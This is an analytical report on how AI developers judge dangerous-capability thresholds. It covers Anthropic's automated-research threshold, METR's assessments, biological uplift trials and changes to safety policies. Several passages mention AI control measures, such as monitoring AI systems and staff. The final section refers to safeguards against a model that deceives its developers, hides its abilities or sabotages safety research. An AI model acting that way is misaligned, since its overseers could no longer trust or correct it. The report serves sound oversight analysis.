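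By June 2026, Anthropic treated its new Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Small samples remained a problem. In a review of Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts.

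The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes another small planning trial. Novices planned the reconstruction of a virus using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3, without knowing which they had. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing the two models measures how much danger Beam's release would add to what is already available, but not how much either model helps compared with the internet. Reflection's wet-lab trials of more capable models were at an early stage.

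### What a decisive trial would need

The size of a decisive trial depends heavily on how many people succeed without a model. If 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished, as in Active Site's trial, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Active Site had less than a quarter as many.

Showing that uplift is small is harder still. If the model truly made no difference, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance that the upper end of the confidence interval falls below 1.5 times. If half of the internet group succeeded, about 130 in each group would be enough. Based on these approximate calculations, choosing a task that more people can finish may help more than recruiting thousands of participants.

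Researchers could raise the success rate by giving participants more time. Active Site's participants had about 156 hours each, roughly a month of full-time work, while a serious attacker might persist for many months. Researchers could also count intermediate steps if they chose the steps in advance and had evidence that reaching them predicts success in the whole process. Otherwise, they might measure precisely how many people can complete an easy task without learning how many could complete the whole process.

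But a longer trial makes the delay worse. One solution is a standing trial that recruits continuously and adds each important new model as it appears. Researchers could compare several models with one internet group, as long as they kept recruiting to that group so it stayed current. They would use the strongest model available, with its filters off and the tools an attacker could get, and train participants to use it well. They would also include people with some laboratory experience, because OpenAI's experts thought ChatGPT Agent would help such people most.

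Finally, developers would have to decide in advance how much uplift would justify safeguards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The trial already provides strong evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of a fivefold threshold in the laboratory, but it was far too small to show that they fell short of a threshold of 1.5 times.

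## Staff surveys, expert judgement and the outside evaluators who checked them

Anthropic's capability threshold for models that automate AI research depends on how a company's research with AI compares with the same research without it. A laboratory trial can compare novices with and without an AI model, but nobody can compare a whole AI company with a copy of itself that does its research without AI. Anthropic's attempts to assess this threshold since February 2026 are the best-documented case of a developer using judgement where its tests were no longer useful.

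### The threshold for automated research

If AI models take over much of the work of building AI models, each generation could help build the next one faster, and human oversight might fall behind. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a single model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

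In assessing the doubling, Anthropic must compare the current pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computing power. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A forecast is enough, because Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling.

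A factor of two is more definite than the "significant" help in the company's biological threshold. But even someone with perfect data would need judgement to apply the words "plausible", "substantial" and "expect".

### A survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its models had saturated most of its automated tests of research tasks, so it relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff who used Opus 4.6.

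METR, which measures AI agents' time horizons, reviewed this argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The miscount matters less than the small sample. Even if all 16 people had said that the model could not do a researcher's job, and they were a random sample of the staff, up to 17 per cent of all staff might still think that it could (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). With 15 answers, the figure would be 18 per cent. However, the error made the result look more reassuring, and a reader of the public report could not have found it.

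Asking more people would have helped less than this calculation suggests, because colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. They use the same model for similar work and hear each other's opinions. If any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.5, the average of 16 colleagues' answers is about as accurate as the average of two independent answers, and adding more colleagues would never make it more accurate than that.

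METR also had evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In its trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. METR had trouble repeating the measurement with newer models because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and because it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR (2026) thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, but considered its data only very weak evidence of how much.

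METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation. AI could speed up research substantially long before it replaced the researchers, and that could be dangerous too. The July policy's second route to the threshold covers this possibility.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests had since shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the revision after seeing non-public material that included the survey questions. In the updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

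### An acceleration of just under two

Over the following months, Anthropic's evidence shifted from what one model could do to how fast its models were improving. When progress sped up with Claude Mythos Preview in April, the company interviewed the people behind the advances and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It considered the interviews its most direct evidence but did not publish the details because they would have revealed sensitive research.

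Staff were also reporting that Mythos made them about four times as productive. The AI safety group Redwood Research examined this figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On a straightforward reading, it means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Someone who writes code four times as fast may sincerely report a fourfold gain even though they spend most of the week on other work.

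In its August public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version of the report, which METR read, was less clear-cut. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, though the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

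"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore literally true but misleading. A reader would imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought a figure above two was plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so Anthropic could not have known whether the true figure was above or below 2.

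METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by that date. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

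On the same day METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

The main published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale so that people can compare models that took different tests. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen between March 2024 and then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

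| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Outsiders who can see only released models could reasonably have concluded that progress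 jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

The 80 per cent figure is a guess, and METR called it substantially uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It thought AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

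METR's overall conclusion was itself a judgement. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) puts the pace at about twice that of a year ago, but omits the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

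Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers cannot see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks or forecasts for future models. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also largely missing, although the threshold depends on that attribution.

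The redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But without seeing it, readers cannot tell how large the disagreement is.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR was much more independent than the 16 staff, but Anthropic decided what it could study and publish.

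### Ajeya Cotra's reading

Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thought it already had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she compares METR's findings with the wording of Anthropic's policy. Progress was about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably responsible for most of the continuing acceleration, so both main conditions appeared to be met.

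Cotra then worked out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, the total is two. If the total doubles to four and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms normally contribute twice as much as computing power, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

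Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple version of the Cobb-Douglas model, which economists use to relate inputs to output, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. To make algorithms improve three times as fast without more computing power, AI must make the researchers nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra put the range at four to nine times. She raised her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

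Staff told Anthropic informally that internal models were making them about 12 times as fast, which she thought matched her model surprisingly well. But the match is weaker support than it looks, because the staff figure relies on the kind of self-reports that METR had criticised in May. Her model can also be run in reverse to show what different claims about researchers' speed would imply. The following figures assume that algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and don't account for easy discoveries running out.

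| Speed-up of researchers' work | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

If staff overestimated their speed-up by a factor of two, so that the true figure was six rather than 12, Anthropic would be clearly below the threshold. The table also shows why the amount of code Anthropic produces does not establish whether it has reached the threshold. Anthropic reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this meant coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the code was as good and concise as before. Others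 at METR disagreed. Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output would multiply the overall pace by only about 1.2.

Cotra's reading of the threshold also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares its actual pace of progress with the pace it would have achieved without AI, and with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If AI caused 80 per cent of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have risen to about 1.18, and the actual pace would be only about 1.6 times that. For the second comparison, the baseline depends on which period Anthropic chooses. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. If Anthropic took its baseline from the fastest months after reasoning models arrived, its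 recent progress would look less exceptional.

The statistics are also consistent with both views. If the uncertainty in METR's estimate is roughly bell-shaped on a ratio scale and centred on 1.9, there is about a 40 per cent chance that the true figure is above two. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but so was the view of the researchers who leaned the other way about July.

### The prospectus and the system card

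On 10 November, Anthropic filed another version of its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It now wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

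In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers. METR had tested an early version in September and found it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR drafted the summary of its tests, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

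The two November statements are compatible because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's future pace. But they show that, because of the word "expect", Anthropic could meet the threshold without any of its models having crossed it.

This reverses the pattern of May 2025, when Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards without determining that Claude Opus 4 had reached the biological threshold. In November 2026 it made the determination first and was still "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans for this situation, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks for dangerous aims in its models. It separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says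 it cannot commit to following alone.

The determination is hard to falsify because Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, say how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. If progress slowed in 2027, Anthropic could say that the relevant models had not arrived yet. Some of the forecasts that METR saw might make the prediction testable, but they are redacted.

A prospectus also gives a company mixed incentives. Investors can sue if it leaves out an important risk, which encourages candour, but they may also welcome news that the company's research is speeding up. These incentives don't show that Anthropic was wrong, but they are reasons to want the forecast from someone who isn't selling the shares.

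### Why waiting for the evidence means acting late

The strongest argument for allowing decisions to rely on expectations is that evidence about the pace of research arrives late. By the time a new model's scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind that model is already months old. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

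Even a year of scores is not enough for a precise answer. METR's interval, based on data from October 2025 to October 2026, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A developer that waited for the whole interval to rise above two might wait much longer, and if the pace of progress had doubled, every six months of waiting would bring as much progress as a year did before.

Better tests may not close this gap. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Its later assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. The developer must therefore use judgement if it is to act in time.

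But the argument from lagging evidence is weaker when the early action is more burdensome. Keeping detailed records of AI development is fairly easy, and a 40 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold is more than enough reason to do it. If the policy had required Anthropic to stop training models, the same evidence might not have been enough, and the company would also have had a strong incentive to forecast less acceleration. A threshold definition that includes forecasts gives a developer room to conclude either that it has crossed the threshold or that it has not.

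### What makes expert judgement sound

People in other fields also have to make decisions about events they cannot observe in time. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked experts for probabilities of severe reactor accidents, most of which had never happened. During the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in the 1990s, volcanologists gave probabilities that helped the authorities decide which areas were safe. These exercises, called structured expert elicitation, follow rules designed to make judgements easier to check.

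The mathematician Roger Cooke set out one of the best-known methods for combining expert judgements in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate for an unknown quantity. The true value should fall between the low and high estimates 90 per cent of the time. The experts also answer seed questions in their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers give more weight to experts whose ranges usually contain the true value and are narrow enough to be useful.

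Ten seed questions can be enough to expose serious overconfidence. A well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of the ten true values, and have only about a 1 per cent chance of containing six or fewer. An expert whose ranges contain only five is almost certainly making them too narrow, and the organisers should give less weight to that expert's answer to the question that nobody can check.

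Independence matters because the 16 colleagues' judgements were so correlated that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and anonymously, read each other's reasons, and then revise their answers. This prevents a senior person from setting the answer for everyone else. It cannot remove a bias that all the experts share, so the organisers also need experts from different employers with different prior opinions.

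Experts should also state probabilities in numbers. METR thought a crossing by July "plausible", while most researchers leaned against one. Either description could mean 15 per cent or 45 per cent. A policymaker might respond differently to those two numbers, and nobody can measure the accuracy of forecasts that say only "plausible".

| | February staff survey | METR's assessment | November determination |
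|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | METR doubted that staff could judge AI's effects accurately | Test scores support the estimate of pace, but AI's share of it is a guess | Outsiders cannot score the unpublished forecasts |
| Independence | 16 Anthropic staff | Outside team, with Anthropic controlling redactions | Anthropic's own decision |
| Stated probabilities | Coarse answer options | An interval for the pace, but only words for whether Anthropic had crossed by July | None in the prospectus |

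METR's work comes closest to sound elicitation. METR measured what it could and published the uncertainty, so the charge that judgement has replaced measurement is weakest there. The charge is strongest against the February survey. Anthropic's November determination falls in between, because the company had a great deal of data but did not show how it got from the data to its decision.

A proper elicitation on this threshold would be feasible. Before each new model, a panel of Anthropic staff, METR researchers and sceptical outsiders could estimate its benchmark scores, how long it will take to train, and how much faster volunteers will complete a set of research tasks with it. These would serve as seed questions, since their answers would be known within months. The panel would also estimate the pace of progress over the following year and how much of it AI would cause. Anthropic could promise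 to act if the panel's weighted probability of a doubling exceeded, say, 25 per cent, so that it could not decide afterwards what counted as an expectation.

Recent forecasts suggest that the scoring would be worthwhile. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR's interval for Anthropic's pace starts at 1.5. Showing that these forecasters are poorly calibrated would take a record of 20 or 30 such forecasts rather than a single surprise.

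Seed questions have limits too. Someone who predicts next month's scores well may have no special insight into whether AI will transform research, just as Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a good record on ordinary events is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Their objection is weaker for forecasts of the pace of progress, because each new model provides another observation and a forecast for the next year can be checked at the end of it. It is stronger for estimates of the share of progress due to AI, which nobody can observe directly.

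Secrecy is a weaker objection to eliciting expert judgements than to publishing the evidence. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk even though Anthropic removed most of the supporting material. A panel could similarly read the confidential forecasts and publish only each member's probabilities and past accuracy. This would reveal little that could help a competitor build a better model.

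## Written rules and the record of how developers applied them

In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met a threshold whose definition it had written itself and had last revised in July. It also judged for itself that the evidence was sufficient. A developer with that much control could apply its thresholds when convenient and avoid them otherwise, which is what critics mean when they say that developers choose when thresholds bind. Whether the critics are right depends on what the written policies require and how developers have used the freedom that remains.

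### Who decides and what happens in doubt

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that applied to Claude Opus 4 put the burden of proof on staff who thought a model was safe. They had to identify the most likely and most serious ways to misuse it, and produce "strong evidence" from tests that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough. Before releasing a model, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but they did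 not need approval from either.

If the case fell short, Anthropic had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" by applying the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, Anthropic anticipated a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it would be unable to rule out the risk "to our satisfaction". Anthropic was therefore following a rule when it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, and the word "precautionary" makes the decision sound more voluntary than it was. Its discretion was in judging what counted as "to our satisfaction", because nobody outside the company determined how good the case for safety had to be.

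The policy left less room for judgement until October 2024, when it still relied on tests specified in advance and on a sixfold buffer, intended to give warning while a model was still well short of danger. Anthropic dropped the fixed tests because its most accurate tests changed too often to be specified in advance. It dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. In announcing the change, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

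OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, compares a model's results with "indicative thresholds", scores that the company has set beforehand. The Preparedness Framework also allows for "holistic judgment", so the scores alone do not determine the result. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The group may find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. This list of options is not exhaustive, but it does not include treating a model as High without deciding whether it has crossed the threshold. The closest provision commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. OpenAI's framework thus permitted the precautionary activation for ChatGPT Agent but, unlike Anthropic's, did not clearly require it.

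Google DeepMind also decides internally. According to the tracking site ConductAtlas, a designated governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that a model is safe, before the company releases the model broadly. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, as part of normal development, and that its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". In April 2026 it added a type of threshold called Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. A review of that update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the new levels but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

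Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to relax their safeguards. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and created a serious risk for the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model that passes a threshold without equivalent protections, find that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

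### The designations

The table lists some of the designations developers made between May 2025 and November 2026. The last column gives a standard term for each company's statement, with a note where the original wording was less clear.

| Date | Developer and model | Domain and level | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Weapons, CBRN-3 | Not ruled out |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Weapons, CBRN-4 | Ruled out |
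| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Weapons, CBRN-3 | Ruled out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent | Biology, High | Treated as |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons, Uplift Level 1 | Not ruled out |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cybersecurity, critical level | Ruled out |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Biology, High | Treated as |
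| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Biology, High | Treated as |
| November 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cybersecurity, High | Ruled out |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity, High | Treated as, because not ruled out |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research | Ruled out, with growing difficulty |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Known chemical and biological weapons | Treated as |
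| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Cybersecurity, Critical | Ruled out (assessed at High) |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cybersecurity, Critical | Crossed |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated research | Not crossed, but "uncertain" |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Automated research | Crossed, on the expected pace of progress |

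None of the biological entries in the table is a definite crossing. The only model that a developer declared to be over a threshold is Astra, in cybersecurity, where researchers can safely test the dangerous act itself. This fits the defenders' view that developers hedge because biology is hard to measure, not simply to keep their options open.

OpenAI's label has nevertheless become routine in biology. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) applies it to a coding model "like other recent models". GPT-5.3-Codex scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, as did every other model in the comparison, though OpenAI tested it without web access. When OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model does not look less capable than it is. These choices lean towards safety, but it is unclear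 what result would now lead OpenAI to remove the label.

OpenAI had a clearer rule for cybersecurity, based on three tests: hacking puzzles at a professional level, attacks on real flaws in web applications, and multi-step operations in a simulated network. It regarded strong results on all three as necessary for High capability but not sufficient, so a model that failed any of them was below the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all. OpenAI had already used the procedure to clear a model in November 2025, when it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High, though it predicted that a model soon would.

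The margin was small, however. OpenAI said that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency required for High. On the web-application test, which measures consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex 90 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

Public statements did not always match the formal designation. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold. But Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which implies that the model had crossed the threshold.

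### Changing the rules before a release

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its first policy to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it had not specified the ASL-4 safeguards. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported this in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and the company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the next level.

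Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. It disclosed this in the policy's changelog, explaining that thresholds do not come in neat levels. Its website summary includes only the replacement, a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards. The change did not affect whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4, because Anthropic could compare the model with the capability threshold without having designed the safeguards. But the old promise would have required the company to design its next safeguards before it urgently needed them.

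A second amendment took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to protect against. It now excluded every employee who had, or could request, access to the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning assumes that a thief would not publish the weights, since publishing them would give large numbers of people an unguarded model at once.

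The public does not know whether Anthropic could have met the old security standard on the day of release, so the amendment may or may not have prevented a breach. Its timing alone is weak evidence that Anthropic changed the standard for convenience. The company issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and a developer that amends its rules and releases models that often will regularly do both around the same time.

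Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed much more. Williams and Freund explain that under the earlier versions, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that no company could make AI safe alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps this division, and the company's own plans include a promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections.

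| | May 2025 (version 2.2) | July 2026 (version 3.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Help for capable groups | Substantially improving a moderately resourced state programme, for example by greatly speeding up existing work | Replacing the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon, so that a well-funded team could do the whole job without one |
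| If Anthropic cannot rule out a crossing | Act as though the model has crossed | No general rule |

The novice threshold became narrower, but this has had no obvious effect on the filters because Anthropic promises to keep them. The May 2026 change to the threshold for capable groups could matter more. A model that halved the time a state programme needed, without replacing any of its leading scientists, would probably have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said the revision would better track the threat it was concerned about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accepted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that scenario.

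Losing the rule about doubt matters more than either narrower definition. In 2025, Anthropic had to apply the safeguards whenever it could not make the case for safety. Under version 3.4, the company publishes its reasoning and says whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, but the policy has no general rule for what happens if the company does not know. For automated research, the phrase "observe or expect" partly fills this gap by letting a forecast count as well as an observation.

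### Whether the label avoids a duty

A commenter asked whether "as if" had let Anthropic technically keep an earlier commitment. It could have if "reach ASL-3" in the 2023 promise required a definite finding, because Anthropic only treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic had already withdrawn the promise, so it did not need the distinction.

Under the policy in force in May 2025, calling the activation precautionary relieved Anthropic of almost no obligations. The company still had to apply the same safeguards, check the model against the next level and review its thresholds, as it would have after a definite finding. One arguable exception was its promise to notify the US government if a model "requires" more than ASL-2, since Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need.

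The label matters more at OpenAI's Critical level. When a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, it paused only the work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a broader slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent.

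OpenAI took these costly measures before it had determined that Astra was Critical. But without that determination, it could choose which work to stop. The framework's wording also creates an odd incentive to write new safeguards early. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards, so if it wrote them while a model was merely "not ruled out", the halt would already be over when it announced that the model had crossed the threshold. Preparing early is desirable because it brings the safeguards forward, but it means that the promised halt might never happen.

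In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before declaring that Astra had reached Critical, it still described the update as future work.

Anthropic's current policy has a similar gap. It requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors uses the same term. In November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold as a company but that Mythos 5.2 probably had not. On a literal reading, Anthropic could therefore announce that it had crossed the threshold without having any highly capable model, and neither duty would apply. Anthropic has not said that it reads the policy this way,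 and the policy says the threshold reflects its definition of highly capable models, which suggests the gap was unintentional.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented accusation that a developer broke its own rules concerns a model for which the developer had taken precautions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. Those safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, meaning that the model itself might deceive its developers, hide its abilities or sabotage safety research.

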